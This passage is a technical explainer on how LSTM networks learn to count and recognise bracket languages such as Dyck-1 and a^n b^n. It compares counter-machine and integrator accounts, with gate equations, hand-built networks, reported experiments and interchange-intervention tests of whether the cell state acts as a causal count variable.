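# How LSTMs count and match brackets: the counter account and the integrator account compared

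## What are the counting tasks, and what does an LSTM have to work with?

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a type of recurrent neural network. It reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the design in 1997. Transformers have since largely replaced LSTMs in language processing, but small LSTMs remain useful to theorists, who can train them on artificial languages with fully known rules and then examine their internals to see what they learned.

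An LSTM trained on the simplest of these languages usually learns to keep a running count. On balanced brackets, it tends to develop an internal number that goes up at each opening bracket and down at each closing one. Some researchers treat that number as a variable in a small program, while others treat it as the state of an integrator, a system that sums its inputs. The two descriptions are hard to tell apart on short strings, and most of the interest is in what happens on long ones.

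### The languages

In formal language theory, a language is a set of strings over an alphabet, and a recogniser is a device that accepts the strings in the set and rejects all others. Five languages are relevant here.

| Language | Strings that belong | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | a run of a's, then equally many b's | `aaabbb` | `aaabb` |
| a^n b^n c^n | equal runs of a's, b's and c's, in that order | `aabbcc` | `aabbc` |
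| Dyck-1 | correctly balanced brackets of one type | `()(())` | `())(()` |
| Shuffle-2 | a Dyck-1 string in round brackets and another in square brackets, interleaved in any way | `([)]` | `([)` |
| Dyck-2 | balanced brackets of two types, properly nested | `([])` | `([)]` |

The two Dyck-1 examples come from *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025). The rejected one has three opening and three closing brackets, but it fails at the third symbol, a closing bracket with no earlier opening bracket left to match. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, state the rule as a running sum from left to right, in which each opening bracket adds 1 and each closing bracket subtracts 1. A string belongs to Dyck-1 if the sum never drops below zero and ends at zero.

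That running sum is the depth, the number of opened brackets not yet closed. For `(()())` it moves like this:

```
depth 2           *       *
depth 1       *       *       *
depth 0   *                       *
symbol        (   (   )   (   )   )
```

For a^n b^n, where depth is the number of a's not yet matched by a b, the same plot would rise once and then fall. In a Dyck-1 string, depth can switch between rising and falling any number of times. Suzgun and colleagues call counting with no limit on these reversals "dynamic counting", and they chose Dyck-1 because earlier work had shown LSTMs counting only on languages with one or two reversals.

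The other languages need more than one number. For a^n b^n c^n, a recogniser can use one count to compare the a's with the b's and a second to compare the b's with the c's. Shuffle-2 needs one depth per bracket type. In `([)]` the round depth runs 1, 1, 0, 0 and the square depth runs 0, 1, 1, 0. Neither depth goes below zero and both end at zero, so the string is in Shuffle-2. Dyck-2 excludes it because the round bracket closes while a more recently opened square bracket is still open. The two depths do not record which bracket opened last, so a recogniser for Dyck-2 needs something like a stack.

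### Two ways of setting the task

One format is next-symbol prediction, which Suzgun and colleagues took over from Felix Gers and Schmidhuber's work of 2001. The network receives a valid string one symbol at a time, and after each symbol it must output the whole set of symbols that could legally follow. There is one output per symbol, a value above 0.5 counts as "allowed", and the network gets credit for a string only if every set is right. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, give the target a formal definition. For a language L and a prefix u,

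```
NEXT(u) = { a : some continuation v puts u a v in L }  ∪  { end, if u is in L }
```

The targets depend on the language as well as the string. After reading `([`, a network must allow only the square bracket to close in Dyck-2, but either type in Shuffle-2.

In Dyck-1, the symbols that can follow a prefix of a valid string depend only on whether the prefix's depth, d, is zero. An opening bracket is always allowed, since enough closing brackets later will balance it. A closing bracket is allowed only if d is at least 1, and the string may end only if d is 0. The correct output is therefore "either bracket" when d is above zero, whether it is 3 or 30, and "an opening bracket or the end" when d is zero. For `(()())`, the first answer is correct for five steps and the second at the sixth. The network still has to keep track of d to tell when it returns to zero, but it never has to output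 the value. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, accordingly describe the task as equivalent to sorting complete strings from incomplete ones.

They also point out its limit. Valid strings never take the depth below zero, so neither the training data nor the scoring determines what the network does below zero. A device that sums the brackets and checks for zero at the end would report `())(()` as complete, because its sum runs 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0. This device recognises a looser language, with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in any order. The same researchers switched to that language for their single linear cell in El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, because such a cell cannot treat negative sums differently from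 positive ones. They called datasets containing only valid strings "unnecessarily limiting".

A predictor that gets every legal set right can also be used to decide membership, by checking at each step whether the symbol that arrives was in the set just predicted. On `())(()`, the check fails at the third symbol, because the depth is zero and the predicted set has no closing bracket in it. But this check runs in a loop outside the network. A perfect score on valid strings is therefore good evidence of a count and a zero test, but no evidence that the network itself detects errors.

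The second format is whole-string classification. The network reads the entire string, and a classifier uses the final state to label it "valid" or "invalid". This matches the textbook definition of a recogniser, but training is harder because, as Butoi and colleagues note, each string supplies a single bit of feedback, and only at the last step. Experimenters also have to construct invalid strings. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, drew the run lengths for theirs independently and made sure that at least one differed from the rest. Butoi and colleagues generated half their candidates at random and half by applying a few random edits to valid strings.

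The choice of invalid strings strongly affects measured accuracy. Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, trained LSTMs on a^n b^n c^n with strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths 41 to 500. Average accuracy was 99.3% with random invalid strings, 90.2% when the invalid strings were a limited number of edits away from valid ones, and 74.4% when they were near misses, such as one a too few and one b too many. With random invalid strings, networks averaged 93.1% even when their recurrent weights stayed frozen at their random starting values and only the final classifier was trained. High accuracy at telling valid strings from invalid ones therefore does not by itself show that a network counts.

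### Inside the LSTM

An LSTM carries two lists of numbers between steps, the cell state c and the hidden state h. At step t it takes in the current symbol, coded as a list x with a 1 in that symbol's place and 0 elsewhere, and computes:

```
forget gate     f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)
input gate      i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)
output gate     o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)
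candidate       g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)
cell state      c_t = f_t · c_{t-1} + i_t · g_t
hidden state    h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t)
```

The W's, U's and b's are the weights that training adjusts. The function σ squashes any number into the range 0 to 1, and tanh into the range −1 to 1. Each of the first four lines takes a weighted sum of the current symbol and the previous hidden state, then squashes it. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state is kept. The candidate is the proposed change, up or down, and the input gate sets how much of it is added. The output gate sets how much of the new cell state passes into the hidden state. The next step's gates and the output layer receive the hidden state but not the cell state. With several units, the last two lines apply to each unit separately.

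Take a network with a single unit and some invented weights. Before the step, c is 1.80 and h is 0.80, and an opening bracket arrives. Suppose the forget gate's weight for that symbol is 1.0, its weight on h is 0.5 and its bias is 2.6. The sum is 1.0 + 0.4 + 2.6 = 4.0, and σ(4.0) is 0.982. Suppose the corresponding sums for the input gate, output gate and candidate come to 3.0, 2.0 and 1.5. That gives 0.953, 0.881 and 0.905. Then

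```
c = 0.982 × 1.80 + 0.953 × 0.905 = 1.768 + 0.862 = 2.63
h = 0.881 × tanh(2.63) = 0.881 × 0.990 = 0.87
```

The cell state has risen by 0.83 and the hidden state h by only 0.07. An output layer can still tell from h whether a closing bracket is allowed. If it computes σ(10h − 4), the output is 0.99 here and would be 0.02 at h = 0.

The cell state is the only quantity in the list that does not come out of a squashing function, as El-Naggar and colleagues stress in their 2022 paper. The gates stay between 0 and 1, and the candidate and hidden state between −1 and 1, but the cell state can grow by almost 1 at every step without limit. This makes it the natural place to keep a count that runs past the lengths seen in training. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a close relative of the LSTM, has no equivalent, because its state is always a weighted average of the old state and a squashed candidate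 and so stays between −1 and 1.

The squashing in the hidden state h makes it a poor guide to how large the count is. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh(10) and tanh(11) both round to exactly 1, so counts of 10 and 11 give the same hidden state if the output gate is the same. Counts near zero are much easier to distinguish, since tanh(0) is 0 and tanh(1) is 0.76. The hidden state is therefore a good guide to whether the count is zero, which is what the Dyck-1 task requires.

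### Two accounts of the same number

The counter account, as Weiss and colleagues present it, treats the LSTM as a counter machine, an automaton with a few discrete states and one or more counters that it can raise or lower by a fixed amount or compare with zero. Their machine for a^n b^n adds 1 on every a and subtracts 1 on every b. It uses its discrete states to check that no a follows a b, and accepts if it has reached the b's and the counter is at zero. An LSTM can do the same by using one component of its cell state as the counter, provided its gates are close to their limits. Calling that component a variable means more than saying that it rises and falls with depth. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, there must also be a translation from network states to program states such that changing the network's state,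 running it and translating the result gives the same answer as making the matching change in the program and running that. For example, if the cell state at depth 1 is overwritten with its value from another string at depth 3 (an interchange intervention), the network should now treat the string as complete after three closing brackets instead of one. The variable need not be a single unit. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, look for it in directions that span many units, and they describe the number variables they find in recurrent networks as graded rather than fully discrete.

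The integrator account comes from physics and neuroscience. Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, define a dynamical system as a set of variables plus the rules for how they change over time, and its state as the values of those variables at one moment. An integrator is a dynamical system whose state adds up its past inputs. Each input pushes the state some distance, and between inputs the state stays where it is, or nearly. The integrator account therefore describes an LSTM by continuous quantities rather than whole numbers. These are how far each symbol pushes the state and how much of the stored total leaks away per step. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, found this behaviour in LSTMs trained to judge whether reviews were favourable.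 Words such as "great" pushed the state one way along a line of nearly stable points (an approximate line attractor), "horrible" pushed it the other way, and neutral words barely moved it. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest-fading component of the state had a decay time of around 1,000 words. The average review was about 175 words, so the leak hardly mattered at the lengths the network met. For brackets, each opening bracket counts as an input of +1 and each closing bracket as −1, and the total is the depth.

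### Why brackets suit the comparison

The correct algorithm for Dyck-1 fits in one sentence, which makes it easier to tell whether a network has found it, approximated it or done something else. This is hard to tell with film or restaurant reviews, because nobody can write down the correct algorithm for them. The networks can also be tiny. Suzgun and colleagues found that an LSTM with a single hidden unit can learn Dyck-1, and in that network the count can only be in the one cell state. Geiger and colleagues remark that artificial networks give researchers a kind of access that neuroscientists can only imagine. In a network this small, researchers can record every number at every step and overwrite any of them.

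The other advantage of these tasks is that a short program can generate valid strings of any length, along with the correct answer at every position, so a test can go as far beyond the training data as needed. In the 2022 experiments, El-Naggar and colleagues trained one-unit networks on strings of at most 50 symbols and then ran them on strings of 1,000. A counting error too small to change any answer at length 50 has twenty times as many steps to build up in the longer strings.

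## How can one LSTM cell count, and do trained networks do it?

A single LSTM cell can count exactly if its gates are at their limits, and weights that put them there are easy to write down. Trained networks usually come close to this solution but don't match it exactly. This section starts with the abstract machine the cell is supposed to imitate.

### The counter machine

Weiss and colleagues define a simplified k-counter machine, which has a finite set of states and k counters, each holding a whole number that starts at zero. On every symbol, the machine adds 1 to each counter, subtracts 1 from it, sets it to zero or leaves it alone. It also moves to a new state, which depends on the current state, the symbol and one bit per counter that records whether the counter is at zero. After the last symbol, it accepts or rejects based on its state and those bits. The machine can't distinguish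 a counter at 3 from one at 300 except by how many subtractions each takes to reach zero.

A machine for Dyck-1 keeps the depth in one counter and needs two states, "fine" and "failed". If a closing bracket arrives while the counter is at zero, the machine moves to "failed" and stays there. It accepts if it ends in "fine" with the counter at zero. This task is slightly more demanding than that of the machine Weiss and colleagues give for a^n b^n, which does not check its counter until the string ends.

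In their definition, the current symbol alone determines how the counters change. Weiss and colleagues note that LSTMs don't have this restriction. For example, they can learn a^n b a^n, where each a must add to the counter before the b and subtract from it afterward.

The machine's memory is limited. On a string of length n, each counter can take at most 2n + 1 values, so a machine with one counter and three states has at most 63 configurations after 10 symbols. There are 1,024 strings of 10 symbols over a two-letter alphabet, so many of them must leave the machine in the same configuration. It therefore cannot reproduce or reverse what it read, and no such machine can recognise palindromes, however many counters it has.

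Older theory credited recurrent networks with much more computational power than this. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that a simple recurrent network can simulate any computer program, but their proof relies on packing a whole stack of binary digits into one number of unlimited precision. Weiss and colleagues estimate that 32-bit arithmetic can hold only about 15 of those digits. A counter needs far fewer bits, because a number up to n takes only about log n bits to store.

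### The gate settings

In the cell state's update rule, c_t = f_t · c_{t-1} + i_t · g_t, each counter operation corresponds to one extreme setting.

| Operation | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | New cell state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 | c + 1 |
| Subtract 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | c − 1 |
| Hold | 1 | 0 | any | c |
| Reset | 0 | 0 | any | 0 |

The network compares the cell state c with zero through the hidden state h. When the output gate is 1, h equals tanh(c), which is zero only when c is zero.

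The hold setting also appears in trained networks. An essay published on TOPBOTS describes an LSTM that had to count a's while ignoring X's scattered among them. One unit counted the a's, and that unit's input gate dropped to zero at every X.

Weiss and colleagues argue that extreme gate settings are also easier to reach and keep during training than intermediate ones. A gate stays close to 1 as long as the sum feeding it is large, but holding it at 0.37 would require that sum to stay at one particular value.

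Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, turned this into a general method. Multiplying all of a network's weights by a larger and larger factor pushes every gate towards 0 or 1 and every candidate towards −1 or +1 (Merrill sets aside sums of exactly zero). The limit is a discrete machine called the "saturated" network. In a saturated LSTM, each step can extend the range of a cell's possible values by at most one at each end, so the number of possible values grows in proportion to the length of the string. Merrill also proves that if the saturated network recognises a language, then for any chosen length there are finite weights that classify every shorter string correctly.

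### A one-cell recogniser for Dyck-1

Here is a one-unit LSTM for Dyck-1. All the weights on the previous hidden state are zero, so the gates depend only on the current symbol. The constant 127 comes from *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024), which uses it to saturate the gates of a hand-built network for a^n b^n. In 32-bit arithmetic, σ(127) is exactly 1.

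```
forget gate     f = σ(127) = 1
input gate      i = σ(127) = 1
output gate     o = σ(127) = 1
candidate       g = tanh(127) = +1 on "(",  tanh(-127) = -1 on ")"
```

cell state      c_t = c_{t-1} + g_t
hidden state    h_t = tanh(c_t)

"(" allowed     σ(10)
")" allowed     σ(20h - 10)
end allowed     σ(10 - 20h)
```

The cell state starts at zero. On `(()())` the network goes through these values:

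```
symbol            (      (      )      (      )      )
candidate g      +1     +1     -1     +1     -1     -1
cell state c      1      2      1      2      1      0
hidden state h  0.76   0.96   0.76   0.96   0.76   0.00
")" allowed     0.995  1.000  0.995  1.000  0.995  0.000
end allowed     0.005  0.000  0.005  0.000  0.005  1.000
```

The cell state equals the depth at every step, and all the outputs are on the correct side of 0.5. The same calculation works for strings of any length as long as the depth does not exceed 16,777,216, where adding 1 to a 32-bit floating-point number no longer changes it.

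The gaps between successive values of h shrink quickly with depth. The first four are 0.76, 0.20, 0.031 and 0.004, and each later gap is about a seventh of the one before it. To separate depth 7 from depth 8, the output layer would need a weight of more than a million.

A single cell has to subtract the number of closing brackets from the number of opening brackets before the tanh. If one cell counted opening brackets and another counted closing brackets, both hidden values would be 1 to many decimal places after 12 opening and 10 closing brackets, and the output layer could not detect that two brackets were still open. Weiss and colleagues make the same point about comparing counters in general.

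The flattening also helps to keep the counter's steps the same size. In a trained network the gates usually depend on h, so the size of each step can vary with the count. Once h is close to 1, it hardly changes, and neither do the gates. Dave and colleagues found that a saturated hidden state made the counter updates more consistent in their LSTMs for a^n b^n, but gave the final classifier little information.

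This network tests for zero with a threshold. "End allowed" is above 0.5 whenever h is below 0.5, which happens when c is below about 0.55, including every negative value. *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (2020) identifies this as the main difference between a saturated LSTM and the classical machine. The LSTM can check whether a counter is at most 5, say, while the classical machine can only check whether it is exactly 0. The threshold causes no errors on valid bracket strings, but on `())(()` the one-cell network allows the string to end after the third symbol, when c is −1, and again after the sixth.

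A second unit can fix this by doing the work of the "failed" state. Let its forget gate and candidate stay at 1, and let its input gate be

```
i = σ(100·[symbol is ")"] - 200·h - 50)
```

where h is the first unit's hidden state before the symbol arrives. A closing bracket at depth zero gives σ(50), so the gate opens and the second cell goes from 0 to 1. A closing bracket at depth 1 gives σ(−102), and an opening bracket at depth zero or above gives σ(−50) or less, so in those cases the gate stays shut. The second cell can never fall back to zero afterwards. A string is then valid if and only if both cells are at zero at the end, and the network no longer needs an outside program to check each symbol.

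Lan and colleagues' network for a^n b^n has three cells. Two hold a constant 1, and the third holds the number of a's minus the number of b's. The output gates depend on the current symbol and let through one cell at a time. They pass the first constant after the start marker, the second after an a, and the count after a b. If the last symbol was a b and the count is zero, all three hidden values are zero, and the output layer predicts the end of the string. The network made no errors for n from 1 to 1,500, and Lan and colleagues state that it is correct for every n.

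Some LSTMs get around the tanh in another way, using peephole connections, which are extra weights that feed the cell state directly to the gates. Gers, Schraudolph and Schmidhuber (2002), in *Learning Precise Timing with LSTM Recurrent Networks*, found that a network with peepholes could learn to distinguish events 49 steps apart from events 50 steps apart. Networks with peepholes also produced some of the early counting results.

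### Why a GRU cannot count this way

In a GRU, the gate z sets the weights in an average of the old state and a squashed candidate u:

```
h_t = z_t · h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) · u_t
```

No setting keeps all of the old value and also adds to it, because any weight given to the candidate reduces the weight on the old state.

Suppose we count anyway, with z fixed at 0.9 and a candidate of +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. The first opening bracket moves the state from 0 to 0.1, the second adds only 0.09, and the third adds 0.081. After ten opening brackets the state is 0.65, and five closing brackets then take it below zero. The higher the state, the less an opening bracket adds and the more a closing bracket subtracts, so equal numbers of each do not cancel.

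Saturating a GRU's update gate, z, makes counting harder. When z is 1, the unit keeps its state, and when z is 0, the candidate replaces it. Merrill shows that a saturated GRU unit that starts at zero can therefore hold only −1, 0 or 1. A network with k such units has at most 3^k states, however long the string, so it is equivalent to a finite-state machine with no counters.

The remaining option is to count with gates at intermediate values. Weiss and colleagues mention one scheme, in which the unit divides its state by a constant at every symbol, so that the state runs 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. They point out that the unit could not reverse this operation, so counting down would need a second counter. Any such scheme must also fit all its counts between −1 and 1 and keep the gates at precise, unsaturated values. Weiss and colleagues expected GRUs to learn to count up to the largest value in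 training and not much further. The GRU they trained did worse. Its training strings went up to n = 100, but it accepted strings with one b too many starting at n = 39.

Merrill's own experiments show that a bounded state can support counting over quite long strings. He trained networks with only two hidden units on a^n b^n c, with n between 5 and 1,000, and tested them with n between 2,000 and 2,200. The final c tests the count, since a network must predict it right after the last b. The GRU and the LSTM each predicted 99.9% of symbols correctly, and a simple recurrent network with a squashed state predicted 100.0%. All three predicted every c. Merrill suggests that Weiss and colleagues had less success because they trained on whole-string classification, which gives sparser feedback.

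He then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the networks' states. The simple network's accuracy fell to 49.9% and the GRU's to 53.9%, while the LSTM's stayed at 99.9%. The test somewhat favors the LSTM, since noise of 0.1 is large for a state that has to fit two thousand counts between −1 and 1, and much smaller relative to a cell state with unlimited range. But that range is a real advantage of the LSTM, which can space counts far enough apart that small errors don't matter. The scores don't demonstrate exact counting, because 99.9% accuracy on a string of more than 4,000 symbols allows about four mistakes.

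The claim that GRUs "cannot count" is therefore best read as a claim about saturated networks. In *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020) ranked recurrent designs by what their saturated versions can compute. They conjectured that trained networks follow a similar ranking, and their training experiments supported this. There is also some evidence that saturation occurs outside artificial languages. According to *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021), the gates of LSTMs trained on ordinary text cluster tightly around discrete values.

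### What trained networks do

Gers and Schmidhuber reported the first results in 2001, in *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages*. Their LSTMs learned a^n b^n c^n. To their knowledge, no recurrent network had previously learned a context-sensitive language, a class that a machine with a single stack cannot handle in general.

A year later, Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues described how such networks solve the task in *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*. Their networks had two memory blocks with one cell each, plus peepholes, and were trained with either ordinary gradient training or a Kalman filter. In the typical solution, one block counted up on a and down on b, and a c emptied it. The other did the same for b and c. One block thus handled a^n b^n and the other b^n c^n, as in a hand-written solution with two counters.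 With gradient training on n up to 40, the best networks handled every n up to 500, the largest value tested.

The upward step in these counters was slightly smaller than the downward step, which helps the network find the end of the block. Suppose each a adds 1.00 and each b subtracts 1.01. After ten a's and nine b's the cell is at 0.91, and after the tenth b it is at −0.10. The cell changes sign exactly when the symbols balance, so a threshold at zero detects the balance. An exact counter would then be at zero, right on the threshold. The hand-built Dyck-1 network avoids this by putting its threshold between 0 and 1.

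The steps don't have to be close to 1, either. The cells in these networks did not squash their input, and in their conference slides, Gers and colleagues plot the cell states for a string with n = 6 on a scale from −25 to 20. They contrast this with older recurrent networks, whose states oscillated around fixed points within a bounded range.

Weiss and colleagues trained one-layer LSTMs and GRUs with ten units, more than the task required, on a^n b^n with n up to 100 and on a^n b^n c^n with n up to 50. When they plotted the LSTM's ten cell states over a string of 1,000 a's and 1,000 b's, they could clearly see particular units counting. On a^n b^n c^n, two units clearly acted as counters. The GRU's plots showed no counting as clear as this. Some units may have been counting within a limited range, but they became erratic on long strings.

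They also tested the networks on 1,000 strings per language whose run lengths differed by small random amounts, so many of the invalid strings were nearly valid. The underlying n went up to 200 for a^n b^n. The LSTM classified 100% of the a^n b^n strings and 98.6% of the a^n b^n c^n strings correctly, compared with 87.0% and 86.9% for the GRU. The LSTM's gates were not fully saturated, so its steps were slightly uneven, and past n = 256 the accumulated error made it reject valid strings.

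Suzgun and colleagues moved on to dynamic counting. They trained networks with three hidden units on 10,000 Dyck-1 strings of length 2 to 50, then tested them on 5,000 new strings of the same lengths and 5,000 of length 52 to 100. They ran each design ten times. For Shuffle-2 the networks had four units, and for Shuffle-6, its counterpart with six types of bracket, they had eight. The scores on the longer strings were as follows:

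| Language | Network | Lowest run | Median | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | Simple recurrent | 0.06% | 7.19% | 24.44% |
| Dyck-1 | GRU | 67.68% | 84.38% | 95.58% |
| Dyck-1 | LSTM | 99.98% | 100% | 100% |
| Shuffle-2 | Simple recurrent | 0.54% | 2.75% | 25.58% |
| Shuffle-2 | GRU | 83.70% | 93.12% | 95.18% |
| Shuffle-2 | LSTM | 96.84% | 99.35% | 99.98% |
| Shuffle-6 | Simple recurrent | 0% | 0.15% | 0.64% |
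| Shuffle-6 | GRU | 51.96% | 85.14% | 97.30% |
| Shuffle-6 | LSTM | 82.92% | 98.14% | 99.72% |

On Dyck-1, nine of the ten LSTMs made no mistakes and the tenth got one string wrong out of 5,000. The GRUs were almost as good on strings of the training lengths, with a median of 100% on Dyck-1, and fell behind only on the longer ones. This is the pattern one would expect if both designs had found a way to count but only the LSTM's way extended past the training range. (Dyck-2 defeated all three designs.)

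The longest test strings in Suzgun and colleagues' experiments were only twice as long as the longest training strings, so the scores don't show that LSTMs can perform "unbounded" counting, as the paper concluded. The scores also fell as the number of bracket types increased, and the weakest Shuffle-6 run got about one string in six wrong.

Their plots of the cell states show that in an LSTM trained on Shuffle-6, six of the eight units each followed the depth of a different bracket type, rising and falling almost in parallel with it. One unit is enough for Dyck-1, and they found that two are enough for Shuffle-2, one per counter.

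### What a trace leaves open

Plots like these show that a cell state goes up and down with depth, but not that the network uses it. For example, if we change the output gate's bias in the hand-built Dyck-1 cell from 127 to −127 and leave everything else alone, the cell state on `(()())` still runs 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0, and a plot of it would look perfect. But the output gate is now at 0, so h is 0 at every step and the count has no effect on the network's output, which indicates after every bracket that the string may end.

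If a one-unit network gets the right answers, the count can only be in that unit, so the plot is fairly strong evidence that the unit counts. The evidence is weaker for networks with more units. Suzgun and colleagues found that some units in their networks were counting the length of the string instead of the depth. Length and depth are equal during the a's of a^n b^n, so that half of the plot cannot distinguish between them. Lan and colleagues had a related problem with the best three-unit LSTM they trained on a^n b^n. One of its cells was visibly counting, somewhat inaccurately, but they could not tell what the network was doing with the other two, which might have been correcting the first.

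The count may also be spread over several cells. In cybertronai's *anbn-anbncn*, a small reimplementation of the 2001 experiments, a two-cell network trained on a^n b^n had one cell that acted as a linear counter and another that acted as its complement, so the depth could be read from either cell alone. In the project's three-cell network for a^n b^n c^n, no cell was a clean counter, though the network handled every n up to 29 after training on n up to 10. The project's notes leave open whether some combination of the three cells would reveal two counters.

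A plot of a cell's value can't distinguish a count from a quantity that approximates one. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) says that an LSTM reads "a graded state that drifts with length", in contrast to a discrete count. On a string of 50 brackets, a count and a drifting state would produce nearly the same line. Testing whether the network uses the cell's value as the depth requires an interchange intervention, which overwrites that value in the middle of a string.

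## Is the count a causal variable?

If an LSTM uses its cell state as a count, overwriting the cell state should change how many closing brackets the network predicts. To make this claim exact, an experimenter needs a program with named variables and a rule for reading their values from the network's state.

### A program and a map

A program for a^n b^n needs two variables. Count holds the number of unmatched a's, and Phase records whether the b's have started.

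```
at the start    Count = 0,  Phase = 0
on an a         Count = Count + 1
on a b          Count = Count - 1,  Phase = 1

allowed next    a or b    if Phase = 0 and Count > 0
                b         if Phase = 1 and Count > 0
                end       if Phase = 1 and Count = 0
```

Phase is necessary because the correct symbol for a given count differs between the two halves of the string. A program for Dyck-1 needs only Count, and the reading rule for the hand-built one-unit cell is Count = c.

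Geiger and colleagues write the requirement as an equation:

```
τ( Run(network with a change) ) = Run( program with ω(the change) )
```

Here τ translates network states into program states, and ω translates changes to the network into changes to the program. The strictest version of the definition also gives each program variable its own part of the network, so Count and Phase cannot share a unit. The equation has to hold for altered runs as well as ordinary ones. This rules out the counter behind a shut output gate, because overwriting its c with 3 does not change the network's output.

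In an interchange intervention on the hand-built Dyck-1 cell, we copy the state of a source run that has read `(` into a target run that has read `(((`. We then count the closing brackets needed before the string may end.

```
                               c      h      closings needed
source, after "("              1     0.76          1
target, after "((("            3     0.995         3
target with source's state     1     0.76          1
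```

The program gives the same answer, since setting Count to 1 leaves one bracket to close.

This success is weaker evidence than it looks, because the swap replaced everything the cell remembers, so the target run had to continue as the source run would have. Any one-unit network that handles the source string correctly would pass, whatever its state meant. The test becomes informative when part of the target's state stays in place, such as Phase or the other units in a larger network. For a one-unit network, a harder test is to add 2 to the cell state (and adjust h to match) instead of copying a value. The program then predicts exactly two more closing brackets, at any depth.

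### Why replacing c alone is not enough

If we overwrite c after a step is complete, h still reflects the old value. The mismatch would have no visible effect in the example above, because the network allows a closing bracket whether h is 0.76 or 0.995. But suppose the source has read `()`, so its c is 0. After we copy that c into the run that has read `(((`, the network has c = 0 and h = 0.995. It still allows a closing bracket and forbids the end, the reverse of what the program does when Count = 0. The mismatch disappears at the next symbol, when the cell recomputes h.

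In most trained networks the stale h has a longer effect, because the next step's gates and candidate depend on it. For example, if a cell's forget gate on an opening bracket is σ(3.6 + 0.5h) and we copy a c of 1.80 into a run where h is 0, the gate is 0.973 instead of the 0.982 that the matching h of 0.80 would give. The new cell state is therefore about 0.016 too low, and later steps carry most of the error forward.

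Overwriting c alone can make the hand-built two-unit recogniser reject strings that the program accepts. Its second unit is an alarm that switches on permanently if a closing bracket arrives while the first unit's h is 0. Suppose the network has read `()`, and we overwrite the first unit's c with 3 but leave h at 0. The program now allows three closing brackets. When one arrives, the first unit's c correctly goes from 3 to 2, but the alarm switches on because it reads h, which is still 0. The network then rejects the string however it continues.

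Replacing h alone has the opposite problem. If we set h to 0 after `(((`, the one-unit cell allows the string to end then. But after one closing bracket, c is 2 and h is 0.96, the same values as without the change. A fair swap of a counter unit therefore has to copy both c and h.

### Searching for a variable spread over several units

A trained network may not keep Count and Phase in separate units. For example, one unit might hold Count + Phase and another Count − Phase. Count is then half the sum of the two units, and Phase is half their difference. Suppose we want to copy only Count from a source with Count 3 and Phase 0 into a target with Count 1 and Phase 1.

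| What we copy | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Resulting Count | Resulting Phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (target as it was) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| unit 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| both units | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| the half-sum only | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Only the last row is right. Swapping whole units can't copy Count without also changing Phase, even though both units rise and fall with the count and either would look like a counter in a plot. To copy Count alone, the experimenter has to rotate the axes by 45 degrees and swap the value along one of the new axes.

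Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns which way to turn the axes. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced it to replace brute-force searches over sets of units. If Q is the rotation and D selects the rotated coordinates assigned to Count, the swap is

```
new state = Q⁻¹( (I - D)·Q·target + D·Q·source )
```

The program supplies the correct behaviour after each swap. Gradient descent then adjusts Q, with the network's weights frozen, until the network's behaviour matches the program's as closely as possible. The experimenter measures interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on swaps that were not used to fit Q. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), an IIA of 1 for every variable would indicate that every possible intervention has the same effect in the network as in the program.

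A variable found this way may still have parts. *Finding Alignments* reports perfect alignments for two relations, equality between objects and entailment between words. The representation of entailment could be decomposed into representations of the individual words, but the representation of equality could not. A direction that carries "Count" could likewise be built from two separate tallies, so it is worth testing rival programs too.

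### Repeating one to twenty items

Grant and colleagues applied DAS to GRUs and LSTMs trained on a task closely related to a^n b^n. The network receives between 1 and 20 items, then a trigger symbol, and must produce the same number of responses followed by an end symbol. Psychologists had used a similar task with people whose language lacks number words. The training strings left out the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17.

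The task had three versions. The Multi-Object version used three item symbols and a fourth symbol for the response. The Single-Object version used one item symbol and a different response symbol. In the Same-Object version, a single symbol served as both item and response, so the network had to use the trigger to determine whether to count up or down. Most networks had 128 units. Grant and colleagues trained five per condition and analysed them only once accuracy exceeded 99%.

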